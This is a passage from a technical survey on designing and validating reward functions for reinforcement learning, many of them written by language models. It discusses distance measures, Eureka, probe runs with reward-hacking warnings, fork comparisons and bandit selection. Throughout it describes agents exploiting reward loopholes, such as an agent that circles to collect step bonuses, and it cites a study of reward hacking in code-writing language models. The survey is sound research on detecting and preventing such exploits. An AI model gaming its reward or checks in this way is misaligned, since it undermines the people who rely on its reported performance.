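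| More than three of a monster type | 0 | 0 |
| More than one key | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 45 |

Both levels also get the bonus of 10 per step for keeping the monster counts low. The function adds 5 per step if the key is less than five tiles from the player, and another 5 if it is that close to the door, but these amounts are also the same for both levels.

According to the printed story, the level should have a bat and as few other monsters as possible, so the level with only the bat is better. The reward function scores the other level higher. An agent that erases the last scorpion loses 5 points at that step and gains nothing in return. The level could even have three of each monster, nine in total, without a penalty.

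Baek and colleagues do not state which story the model wrote this function for. One of their four stories requires a bat and a scorpion, which would justify two of the three monster terms. None of the four mentions a spider, although the group elsewhere gives a bat and a spider as an example of required monsters. The model may have written the function for a story they don't list.

Random play could not have revealed the problem. A random level contains about 50 bats, 50 scorpions and 50 spiders, so all three types are present at every step and the terms for having at least one of a type never change. If someone deleted the spider term or turned it into a penalty, the function would return exactly the same 768 numbers, so no statistic computed from them could distinguish the versions. Trying different tiles and finishing the level at random wouldn't help, because the random policy would soon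 fill the grid with spiders again.

The largest term, a bonus of 10 per step, also stays at zero throughout random play, because the chance that a random level has three or fewer of even one monster type is far below one in a billion. A trained agent that clears away most of the monsters will collect the bonus at almost every step. The language model would therefore be adjusting the function's weights using data in which the largest term was always zero.

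### Measuring the distance to another reward function

If a second reward function is known to be correct, one can compare the two directly, but subtracting their values isn't enough. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that doubling a reward changes its values without changing which policies it favours, while a tiny reward and its negative have almost equal values but favour opposite policies.

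Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that ignores harmless differences. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

C(R) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the reward for arriving in s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, and the two cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a set of transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next. The distance is

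D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for a reward and its negative. It would therefore immediately reveal the reversed sign, and the potential of 64,665 would correctly have no effect on it.

Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, which is the return lost, as measured by the correct reward, when an agent follows the best policy for the other reward. The regret is at most

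16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the correct reward. K depends on the data. It has to be large enough that neither reward's best policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the data does. If a policy is certain to make a transition that accounts for one in ten million of the random data, K is at least ten million, and even a tiny distance guarantees almost nothing.

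Researchers built a reward called Mirage to show what can go wrong. An agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near a spot across the wall from the agent, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random play rarely reaches that spot. The table compares Mirage with two rewards that the researchers learned from data, and the last column gives the true return of agents trained on each reward.

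| Reward | Distance from true reward, random play | Distance, random and expert play mixed | Return after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True reward | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random play, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than either learned reward does, but training on Mirage fails badly. Expert play alone is even more misleading. It puts Mirage at a distance of 0.00005 from the true reward, because the expert goes straight to the goal. Mixing expert and random actions works because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones make it wander.

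Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC's regret bound because it is relative to the size of the reward numbers, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return. Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also ignores changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. It then rescales both rewards and measures how far apart they are. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the correct reward R₁. If the other reward, R₂, rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

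J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant for the environment and d is the STARC distance. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some policy change that looks good under R₂ does real damage under R₁. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

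These guarantees apply to the exact distance, but estimates from samples can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, when the true value is 0. They estimated 1.71 between a reward and its negative, so the estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but a low threshold would have rejected a good reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the sample covers few of the possible transitions.

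A low error on a data set is an even weaker guarantee. Skalse and colleagues point out that it applies only to similar data, and optimising the reward leads the agent to different data. For example, agents trained on the dungeon function with the spider bonus would build different levels from agents trained on a corrected version with a spider penalty. Yet on random levels, the two functions have zero error relative to each other, and EPIC would put them at distance 0.

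The larger obstacle is that the comparison requires a correct reward. Someone who had one for the dungeon could train on it, unless it took too much compute to run. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several candidates with each other and trusting the largest group of similar ones, since different methods arrived at the same result. This is less convincing when one language model wrote all the candidates, because they may all contain the same error about the task.

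Replaying recorded behaviour can help test a reward function without a reference reward if someone knows what the function should have accepted. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), language-model agents carry out tasks such as banking and travel booking, and coded rules refuse actions that break a policy. The paper recommends running the untrained model's rollouts through the rules before training and looking for refusals of actions that the task requires. In 26 of 71 training rollouts that completed the task but broke a rule, the rule had refused a legitimate action. The check works because the untrained model can already do many of the tasks. An untrained dungeon agent almost never builds a level that fits the story, so somebody has to train it before there are good levels to replay.

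## Training briefly on the reward and diagnosing the result

In a probe run, the agent trains briefly on the reward function, so its behaviour starts to depend on what the function rewards. This can expose faults that random play leaves hidden. For example, the function from Wang and colleagues gave 0.02 for every step forward and taught the agent to walk in circles. The agent has seven actions, so a random policy steps forward one time in seven and receives about 0.003 per step from the bonus, which looks harmless. After training, the high return alone would have suggested success, and only the success rate of about 5 percent revealed the fault.

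### Eureka and its training curves

*Eureka* was an early system for feeding training results back to the model that wrote the reward. Ma and colleagues set it up as a search:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently.
2. An agent trains once on each function that runs.
3. A success metric scores the trained agents, and the function with the best agent goes through to the next round.
4. GPT-4 receives that function with a summary of its training and writes 16 new versions.
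5. The search stops after five rounds. The researchers repeat it five times from scratch for each task.

That makes up to 400 training runs per task. Each candidate trains with the task's default settings, so the runs are not short. This was practical because the group's simulator runs on graphics processors, and one search took less than a day on a machine with eight of them. Where simulation is slow, researchers have to shorten the runs. The Gran Turismo group trained each candidate for 300 epochs of 6,000 steps, a fifth of the length of a final run. Most of those agents had probably not finished learning, but the group found that they were usually good enough to compare.

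Ma and colleagues call the training summary "reward reflection". It lists the values of every reward component and the success metric at regular points during training. The prompt adds three tips. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a component barely changes, training cannot improve it as written, and the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a component is much larger than the others, the model should scale it down.

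In one printed example, a simulated robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The reward's single component approaches 1 as the object nears the target. Its average rose from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second checkpoint and then hardly changed, which according to the second tip meant that something was wrong with the component. But over the same period the success metric, which counts consecutive successes, rose from 0.83 to 8.83. The component probably stayed flat because each success brings a new random target, so a more skilful hand also has to start over more often. The flat curve would have been misleading without the success metric. GPT-4's next version of the reward scored 10.43, up from a best of 9.29.

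Eureka's rewards beat the hand-written ones on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent. Removing the component curves from the feedback and leaving only the success metric lowered the average score by 28.6 percent on the nine tasks tested. Two rounds of 16 functions also did better than 32 first attempts, so the revisions helped beyond providing extra tries. Some tries were wasted, since *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found pairs of functions in the same Eureka round that differed in little more than their variable names. Component curves are still used in *MLREF*, where the model analyses them and compares the previous round with the best one so far before it plans changes.

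### What Eureka takes from its success metric

Eureka depends on a success metric in every round, and people wrote all 29 metrics. Cardenoso and Caarls object that the system "cannot autonomously define what 'good' performance is". Ma and colleagues also report their results on the same metric that the search uses to select reward functions. They train with the final function five more times, which guards against one lucky run but not against a function that improves the metric more than it improves performance on the task.

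The metric for the running humanoid is the distance it covers. This leaves out posture and safety, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully match what people want. When they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments, the humanoid ran a little slower, but most of the 20 people they asked preferred its gait.

In at least two of the door tasks, the metric seems to contradict the written description. The description of DoorOpenInward has two robot hands close an open door, and the description of DoorCloseInward has them open a closed one. The metrics apparently match the task names instead, since they count a success when the distance between the door handles is above 0.5 in DoorOpenInward and below 0.5 in DoorCloseInward. A search guided by these metrics will favour reward functions that lead to success on the metric, however the model first interpreted the description.

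A simulated robot can also score well in ways that fail on a real one. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally often raises the score, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. When they put a policy from plain Eureka on a real four-legged robot, its forward speed was 0.0 metres per second. After they added safety instructions to the task description, a policy trained on the new reward moved at 1.21 metres per second. Training with varied simulated physics raised the average speed to 1.66.

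Feedback is possible without a metric, but it is less reliable. In Gran Turismo, a vision-language model chose the best agent in each round and a person commented on its driving. All ten final agents stayed within the researchers' limits for collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten did.

### Five hundred episodes and three warnings

Wang and colleagues use far less computation. They work mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that record whether the agent reached its goal, so measuring the success rate takes no extra work. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic, writes one reward function, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. If the agent reaches 95 percent success, the function is used for full training. Otherwise the model receives its own code, the success rate, the mean reward per episode, any applicable warnings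 and a fixed list of common mistakes. It can revise the function up to three times. Full training takes 3,000 episodes and starts with a new, untrained agent.

Three rules produce the warnings.

| Warning | Condition | Suspected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20 percent | The agent collects intermediate rewards without finishing the task |
| Weak shaping | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10 percent | The intermediate rewards are too small to guide the agent |
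| Plateau | Success between 10 and 70 percent, with less than 5 points of improvement, after more than 1,000 episodes | The agent is stuck |

The plateau rule cannot apply in a probe of 500 episodes. The reward-hacking rule would flag the circling agent, whose bonuses pass 0.5 after 26 steps forward. But an agent with a mean reward of 0.3 and a success rate of 5 percent triggers neither of the first two rules.

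The reward-hacking rule can also flag an agent that is learning well. Suppose a function gives 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for opening the door, and the agent does both in every episode but has not yet found the goal. Its mean reward is 1.0 and its success rate is zero. The model then gets a warning in capital letters about reward hacking, and it may remove the bonuses that taught the agent those two steps.

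### One function through three revisions

DoorKey-8×8 is the key-and-door task on an eight-by-eight grid. The first reward function in the sequence that Wang and colleagues print for it gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key while the door was still closed. Holding the key for 25 steps without opening the door therefore gave the agent as much reward as opening it, and opening it stopped the per-step reward.

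| Version | Main changes | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| First attempt | | 29% in the probe |
| First revision | Removes the payment for holding the key; adds one for getting further to the right than before | 67% in the probe |
| Second revision | Raises the bonuses for key and door to 0.5; adds more exploration bonuses | 78% in the probe |
| Third revision | Removes the exploration bonuses; penalises standing still for long | 99% after full training |

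All three probes had success rates above 20 percent, so neither of the working rules should have applied. The model must have found the faults from its code, the two numbers and the fixed list of common mistakes. The list includes advice not to add bonuses at every step and to use "position-based progress tracking", which are the two changes in the first revision. People who knew this kind of environment wrote that advice.

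The third revision went into full training without its own probe run. It turned out well here, but the procedure always trains the newest version, even if an earlier one did better in its probe. Self-alignment in *PCGRLLM* has the same weakness.

### Results over ten seeds

The group repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds per environment, writing new reward functions for each seed. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over the last 100 episodes of full training.

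| Environment | No shaping | Single attempt | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

In three further environments, no method got above 8 percent.

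The gains are largest where the plain reward is too sparse and the task has clear stages, such as finding a key. On KeyCorridor, the refined rewards did much better than the hand-written ones. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping. The refined rewards did 10 points worse on LavaGap, which could be chance, but the single attempts did 26 points worse, which probably is not. The procedure cannot discover that agents do better without shaping because it never runs a probe on the original reward, which would take another 500 episodes.

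Refinement uses up to 4,500 episodes in total, so Wang and colleagues also gave the other methods that many. The longer training made little difference on DoorKey-8×8, where agents without shaping reached 4.7 percent and agents with single-attempt rewards reached 57.9 percent. On KeyCorridor, agents with single-attempt rewards rose from 31.2 to 54.8 percent, so longer training may account for a good part of the apparent gain from refinement there.

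Another experiment shows when a single training run can be trusted. The group trained agents on all 25 combinations of five reward functions and five seeds. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward function accounted for an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success, so one run gives a lot of information about a function. The estimate was 50 percent on KeyCorridor and 7 percent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where one run gives very little information. These estimates are rough, and the interval for KeyCorridor runs from 0 to 90 percent.

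### Where the improvement came from

Only the refining model receives the list of common mistakes, so comparing the refined rewards with the single attempts does not isolate the effect of the probe runs. Wang and colleagues therefore removed parts of the feedback. The table shows success rates in percent.

| What the model receives | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---:|---:|
| No feedback, single attempt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
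| Success rate and mean reward only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| The numbers and the list of common mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| The numbers, the list and the warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

With only the numbers, agents on KeyCorridor did no better than agents without shaping. Adding the fixed list recovered most of the difference. The warnings, the part that diagnoses a particular probe run, came with a further 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference is statistically clear. A single seed accounts for nearly all of the 10 points on DoorKey-8×8. Its success rate was 1 percent without the warnings and 100 percent with them, which raises the ten-seed average by 9.9 points.

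If a fixed list helps so much, the model could have it from the start. In a stricter test, the group gave the model a full description of the interface and the same advice about common mistakes for its first attempt. Refinement then started from the same function, prompt and seed, and added only the probe results, the warnings and the chance to revise. The group ran this test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

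| Model | Environment | Informed single attempt | After refinement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

The better prompt alone improved Haiku's single attempts by about 21 points in both environments. Refinement raised five of the six averages, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for six comparisons.

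That result is weaker evidence against refinement than it sounds. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement helped with four seeds and made no difference with the other six. The test randomly flips the signs of the differences. With four nonzero differences, all positive, the p-value is 2 in 16, or 0.125, which is the smallest possible regardless of the size of the gains. The correction multiplies it by six to give 0.75. Ten seeds are too few to establish a benefit here or to rule one out.

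The group also compared diagnosis with a small search in the style of Eureka, using Haiku, the informed prompt and the same budget of four model calls and 4,500 episodes. The model writes two functions, and each gets a probe of 375 episodes. It then writes two revisions using the probe results but no warnings, and each revision is also probed. The function with the best probe goes into full training. The search averaged 98.4 percent on DoorKey-8×8, against 94.6 for diagnosis, and 61.7 percent on KeyCorridor, against 46.5. Neither difference is statistically clear, but there is no sign that the warnings work better than keeping the function with the best probe. The search may also benefit from testing every function before choosing one.

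### False alarms, or noise

To test which rules matter, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the procedure with three seeds. Removing the reward-hacking rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent. They conclude that the rule had wrongly flagged working reward functions, which led the model to damage them. On DoorKey-8×8, removing the same rule made almost no difference, while removing the weak-shaping rule lowered success from 93 to 64 percent.

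False alarms are plausible, given how the rule treats an agent that has mastered only the early stages. But there is reason to doubt the experiment's figures, because removing the plateau rule, which cannot fire in these probes, lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 18 percent. If chance alone can move the score by 53 points, a rise of 29 points is weak evidence.

The group also varied the mean reward at which the reward-hacking rule applies. A lower cutoff produces more alarms, so it should reduce success if false alarms are the problem. On KeyCorridor, however, success fell as the cutoff rose, from 74.0 percent at 0.3 to 53.2 percent at the usual 0.5 and 48.2 percent at 1.0. On DoorKey-8×8, success rose as expected, from 80.0 to 94.2 to 98.6 percent at the same cutoffs. Each average comes from at most five seeds.

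The main result for KeyCorridor warrants the same caution. The full system scored 86.7 percent over ten seeds, but 71, 55.2, 53.2 and 40 percent when the group reran it for side experiments with three to five seeds each.

### Where there is no success rate

The rules fail on locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot has to run or hop forward. These tasks have no finish line, so the program always records a success rate of zero. In the group's example, the mean reward per episode was around 2,000. Every probe therefore met the condition for reward hacking, so the model kept removing parts of the reward that had been helping.

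For these tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the success rules with a comparison between the two halves of the probe. The new rules give one warning if the average return in the second half is less than 90 percent of that in the first, and another if the two differ by less than 5 percent. This stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the average return was 2,040 with the old rules, 2,215 with the new ones, and 2,190 with a single attempt. On Hopper, it fell from 525 with the old rules to 472 with the new ones. The Hopper agents mostly needed more training, since agents trained on the task's standard reward scored 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600.

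The new rules can miss an agent that has found a loophole. Its return will usually rise, so if the return comes from the generated reward, neither warning will appear. Detecting the circling agent required a measure of success separate from the reward.

### How long a probe should be

Wang and colleagues tried three probe lengths, with three seeds each. The table shows success after full training, in percent.

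| Environment | 300 episodes | 500 episodes | 800 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 67 | 100 | 98 |
| KeyCorridor | 49 | 40 | 100 |

The 67 percent on DoorKey-8×8 comes from one seed that failed completely and two that succeeded. On KeyCorridor, all three seeds reached 100 percent with the longest probes. With so few seeds and such variable scores, the table is only weak evidence that hard tasks need longer probes.

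The group suggests that longer probes give the model less noisy numbers, but sampling error is probably not the main problem. If the true success rate is 20 percent, 500 independent episodes already measure it to within about 2 points, and even 100 measure it to within 4. Probe length has a larger effect on how much the agent has learned by the time the rules are applied. After 300 episodes, an agent with a good reward may still fail most of the time, and the thresholds do not account for that. Using short runs to choose among several rewards raises the same difficulty, because the reward that produces the fastest early learning may not produce the best agent.

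A longer probe also gives the agent more time to find loopholes, but it is hard to know in advance how much time is enough. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied language models that learn to write code through reinforcement learning. They found that when detectable reward hacking began varied substantially between training set-ups and even between repeated runs, and that the initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict it.

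## When a short run can tell which reward is better

A language model can write ten reward functions almost as easily as one, so researchers often have to choose among several. Eureka trains an agent on each candidate and keeps the one whose agent does best. Shorter runs take less compute, but the best reward after a short run may not be the best after a long one.

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) relies on candidate rewards ranking in roughly the same order after a short run as after a full one. It designs rewards for a robot that moves through crowds, and trains a small policy for 8,000 steps on each candidate before any full run of 10 million steps. As evidence, the paper shows that the candidates' scores have similar distributions at both stages, but the distributions would look the same if the best and worst candidates swapped places. A rank correlation would detect a swap,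 and the paper names one as its test but reports no value. The small policy also trains with a different algorithm from the full one, and the choice of algorithm can change whether a reward works.

### Copying one agent and training the copies

*RHyVE* tests directly whether short runs give a reliable order, usually with three candidate rewards:

1. Pause training at a checkpoint and save the agent's full state, including its policy and its predictions of future reward.
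2. Make one copy of the agent for each candidate reward.
3. Train each copy for L more steps on its own reward. These short continuations are called forks.
4. Score all the copies on the same success metric. The reward whose copy scores highest is the winner at that checkpoint.

The copies start with the same skills and history, so any difference between them comes from the rewards or from chance. Comparing them requires a common metric because returns under different rewards are not comparable.

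Three measures help to separate a real winner from a lucky one. The winner margin is the gap in score between the first and second candidates. Agreement is the share of repeated forks that produce the most common winner. Winner entropy measures how widely the wins are spread. If candidate k wins a share pₖ of the forks, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

With four repeats, the entropy of the split in wins between two candidates is 0 bits if one candidate wins all four, 0.81 bits if the wins split three to one, and 1 bit if they split two to two.

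The researchers call a comparison informative if agreement is at least 75 percent and the lower confidence bound on the margin is above 0.01. Every agreement figure they report is 50, 75 or 100 percent, which suggests four repeats. Agreement alone would be a weak test because, with four repeats and three equally good rewards, chance would produce agreement of 75 percent or more a third of the time.

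Testing K rewards at M checkpoints with forks of L steps takes M × K × L training steps. With three rewards, four checkpoints and 400-step forks, that is 4,800 steps, or 19,200 with four repeats. In a test that varied the number of candidates, the forks took 1,732 seconds for three rewards and 5,850 seconds for ten. They identified the best reward every time with three or five candidates, but only half the time with ten. Some search systems produce more than ten candidates. *R^2E* (2026), for example, has a budget of 16 per round, which would take about 2.6 hours of forks at the same rate.

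### Why the order depends on the agent's skill

The main task in *RHyVE* is to open a cabinet with a simulated robot arm. There are three hand-designed rewards. The first is dense and helps the arm get started. The second is task-faithful, meaning it closely follows what counts as success. The third is an alternative for later in training.

An arm that can barely reach the handle will fail under all three rewards, so every copy scores close to zero and small chance differences decide the order. At the earliest checkpoint, the average margins were between 0.00007 and 0.016. A dense reward can also produce a real lead at this stage, because it gives credit for partial progress that the arm can already make. Once the arm reaches the handle reliably, more reward for reaching it adds little, and a reward for opening the cabinet becomes more useful.

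*The RL Perceptron* (2023) finds the same trade-off in a mathematical model. A learner makes 13 decisions per episode and receives a reward if at least n of them are correct. If each decision has two options, a learner that guesses at random gets seven or more right half the time, but all 13 right only once in 8,192 episodes on average. A low n therefore speeds up early learning, but it also rewards episodes that contain mistakes, so the learner ends up less accurate than with a high n.

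The table shows which reward won each informative comparison on the cabinet task. A and B are two of the three candidates, and a dash marks an uninformative comparison.

| Checkpoint | 50-step forks | 100-step forks | 200-step forks | 400-step forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | – | – | A | A |
| 1,500 | B | B | – | A |
| 2,000 | – | – | – | – |

At checkpoint 1,500, B won every 100-step fork and A won every 400-step fork, and both results passed the test. When repeats agree, chance has little influence on the result, but the forks may still be too short. The ranking also does not become steadily more reliable as the agent improves, since nothing at checkpoint 2,000 was informative. The 400-step forks look the most trustworthy because A won all of them at the last three checkpoints, although the margin at the final checkpoint was too uncertain to pass the test.

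### Starting with the dense reward

If the best reward changes during training, an agent could start on one and switch to another. The researchers compared several such schedules on the cabinet task, with eight random seeds each. Peak success is the highest score at any point in training, and final success is the score at the end.

| Training | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task-faithful reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
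| The same, plus as much extra training as the forks use | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward for 50 units, then task-faithful | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for 100 units, then task-faithful | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The shorter warm-up had the best averages, but results varied widely between seeds. Its peak was higher than direct training's on five seeds and lower on three, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). Extra training closed about 70 percent of the gap in peak success but none of the gap in final success, so the warm-up may help mostly with keeping the skill. Rescaling the task-faithful reward to match the dense one raised the peak only to 0.235, so the difference in scale explains little of the gain.

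There is less evidence that the forks can be used to decide when to switch. The warm-up lengths have no stated unit, but they appear to be on the same scale as the checkpoints. If so, the successful switch came at 50, long before the first informative comparison, at 1,000. A separate experiment on timing, also with eight seeds, gave peaks of 0.185 for a switch at 50, 0.018 at 500 and 0.419 at 1,000. The switch at 50 is apparently the same schedule that scored 0.389 in the main comparison, but here it did worse than direct training.

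Other work supports the general idea of starting with an easier reward. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) first trains robots only on the terms that concern the task, then adds penalties for things like jerky movement. On four manipulation tasks, this raised average success from 62.1 to 97.6 percent, with three seeds. One of its rules for switching waits until the task reward levels off and is at least 1.5 times what a random policy earns. The second condition is needed because the reward is also flat before learning starts. The method did not have to discover which terms should come first, because people decided that in advance. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) studies the opposite order, with the sparse reward first.

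### Rewards written by a language model

The cabinet rewards above were hand-designed. *RHyVE* also tests two sets of model-written candidates, one lightly curated and one minimally filtered. The winning reward changed during training in 87.5 percent of cases in the lightly curated set and 50 percent in the minimally filtered set.

The schedule was chosen on three seeds and tested on five others, so that the reported runs were not the ones used to choose it. The table gives peak success.

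| Candidates | Direct, 8 seeds | 50-unit warm-up, 8 seeds | Schedule chosen on 3 seeds | Its score on 5 other seeds |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Hand-designed | 0.215 | 0.389 | Warm-up | 0.394 |
| Model-written, lightly curated | 0.145 | 0.207 | Direct | 0.125 |
| Model-written, minimally filtered | 0.211 | 0.639 | Warm-up | 0.800 |

The largest gain came from the set with the least filtering. For the lightly curated set, direct training did better across the three seeds, but the warm-up did better across all eight. Three runs are evidently too few to choose a schedule when results vary this much.

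The paper also gives a second score for the lightly curated choice, 0.298, which is inconsistent with the first. Five runs averaging 0.298 add up to 1.49, but all eight direct runs add up to only 1.16. The paper's supposed upper limits are also unreliable. Each is the score of the best adaptive schedule for that set, averaged over only two or three seeds, and the limit for the minimally filtered set, 0.369, is well below what the simple warm-up achieved.

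Switching rewards automatically during training did worse. Three rules that switch in response to recent comparisons had average peaks between 0.051 and 0.113 on the cabinet task. Some runs never switched, and others switched too late or to the wrong reward.

### Dividing the budget among candidates

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward function as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play. Each play costs money but gives information about the machine. Here each reward function is a machine, and each play is a short period of training.

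Unlike with the forks, each reward has its own policy, which continues from where it last stopped. *ORSO* trains these policies in slices of one hundredth of a normal run and measures success after each. Splitting a budget of five normal runs evenly among 16 candidates would give each about 31 slices, less than a third of a normal run. *ORSO* instead tries to give more slices to the promising candidates.

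The selection rule that worked best comes from Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2023), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*. Each candidate has a coefficient d, which estimates how fast it falls behind the best possible policy, and a count n of the slices it has received. The next slice goes to the candidate with the lowest value of

d × √n.

All candidates start with the same d. If a candidate's average success is too far below that of the best candidate, even after allowing for uncertainty, the rule doubles the weaker candidate's d. That candidate then reaches the same d × √n with a quarter as many slices, so it receives about a quarter as much training as the best one. A second doubling cuts this to a sixteenth.

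On six simulated control tasks, Zhang and colleagues' *ORSO* scored 56 percent higher at the largest budget than a search that trains with every candidate for the same length of time. They used three seeds per configuration. In a harder test, they gave *ORSO* 96 rewards for a four-legged runner and a budget of 15 normal runs. When they later trained on every reward separately, the three *ORSO* had chosen ranked first, fifth and eighth. Early results must be fairly informative on that task.

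The mathematical guarantee, a bound on the success lost by training on worse rewards, assumes that one reward has the highest cumulative success after every slice, from the first onward, and that its average success keeps rising. Training on that reward may be slow, as long as no other reward produces faster progress at the start. This is a strong assumption, and it fails if a dense reward leads early and a task-faithful one overtakes it. The original result by Pacchiano and colleagues does not require one reward to lead throughout, but its bound is looser and depends on the best candidate's worst period.

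A reward that improves late may also be discarded before it can overtake the others. Suppose a task-faithful reward would overtake the dense one after 40 slices, but its poor start means it gets only a quarter as many slices as the dense one. When the dense reward has had 100 slices, the task-faithful one has had about 25. *ORSO* then discards the whole set, asks the language model for new rewards and starts new policies. Half of the new rewards are variations on the best one so far, here the dense one.

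*ORSO* also needs a predefined success metric, as do the forks, and Zhang and colleagues name this as a key limitation.

### What to do when the ranking is unstable

If every candidate scores close to zero, the first thing to try is more training before the comparison, or longer forks. The extra training also needs a reward. A dense one is reasonable, but the comparison then applies to an agent with the habits it learned from that reward.

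If the agent can do part of the task and the best candidate changes with the length of the forks, it makes sense to keep several candidates. Successive halving does this by training all candidates for a while, dropping the worse half, and giving the rest more time before the next cut. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) used it to choose a training setting other than the reward. The method took about half as much training as trying every option and worked well on most tasks, but missed the best option for one robot. Early cuts can remove rewards that help only late in training, so it is sensible to keep at least one candidate that is faithful to the task, even if it ranks low at first.

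Sometimes there is no good basis for choosing a reward. *RHyVE* also included a task in which a robot arm stacks cubes. It compared three schedules with three seeds each, and the highest average peak was 0.0028. All three schedules failed, so it is more useful to try new rewards or an easier version of the task than to rank them. When the agent does learn but the comparisons remain ambiguous, *RHyVE* recommends against switching rewards.

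On a ball-balancing task, all three schedules reached the maximum score of 499 on all five seeds, so more training cannot separate them on that metric. To find any differences in behaviour that matter, someone would have to compare the agents directly, which they can do from recorded rollouts without further training.

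## Comparing how the reward and a judge rank the same rollouts

A reward function ranks any set of rollouts by return, and a judge can rank the same rollouts by how well they do the task. Where the rankings differ, either the reward or the judge is wrong. If the judge is reliable, the differences show what to revise in the reward. The comparison needs no training beyond what produced the rollouts, and the same recordings can be reused to test every new candidate reward.

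### Fitting the weights to a language model's ranking

Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, use a language model as the judge. They build on a method that Zeng and Xu (2023), in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, had tried on touching, lifting and pushing objects. The model first describes the skill in words, picks out the sensor readings that matter, and lists what the robot should and should not do. It then writes a reward function made of features, such as the distance from the gripper to a handle, each with a numerical weight. Zeng and Xu expect a language model to choose sensible features but poor numbers, so the features stay fixed and the rankings correct the weights:

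1. Train the policy on the current reward.
2. Collect ten rollouts, five from the latest policy and five from the replay buffer, a store of earlier experience.
3. Order them by return, and have the language model order them by how well they did the task.
4. Find the pairs on which the two orders disagree. Zeng and Xu add an equal number of pairs on which they agree, so that the update does not undo what the reward already gets right.
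5. Look for weights that fit the model's preferences better, then return to the first step.

Five rollouts from one policy may look nearly the same, so Zeng and Xu also use older rollouts from the replay buffer, picked from across the range of returns. They have the model group rollouts of similar quality so that it only compares clearly different ones.

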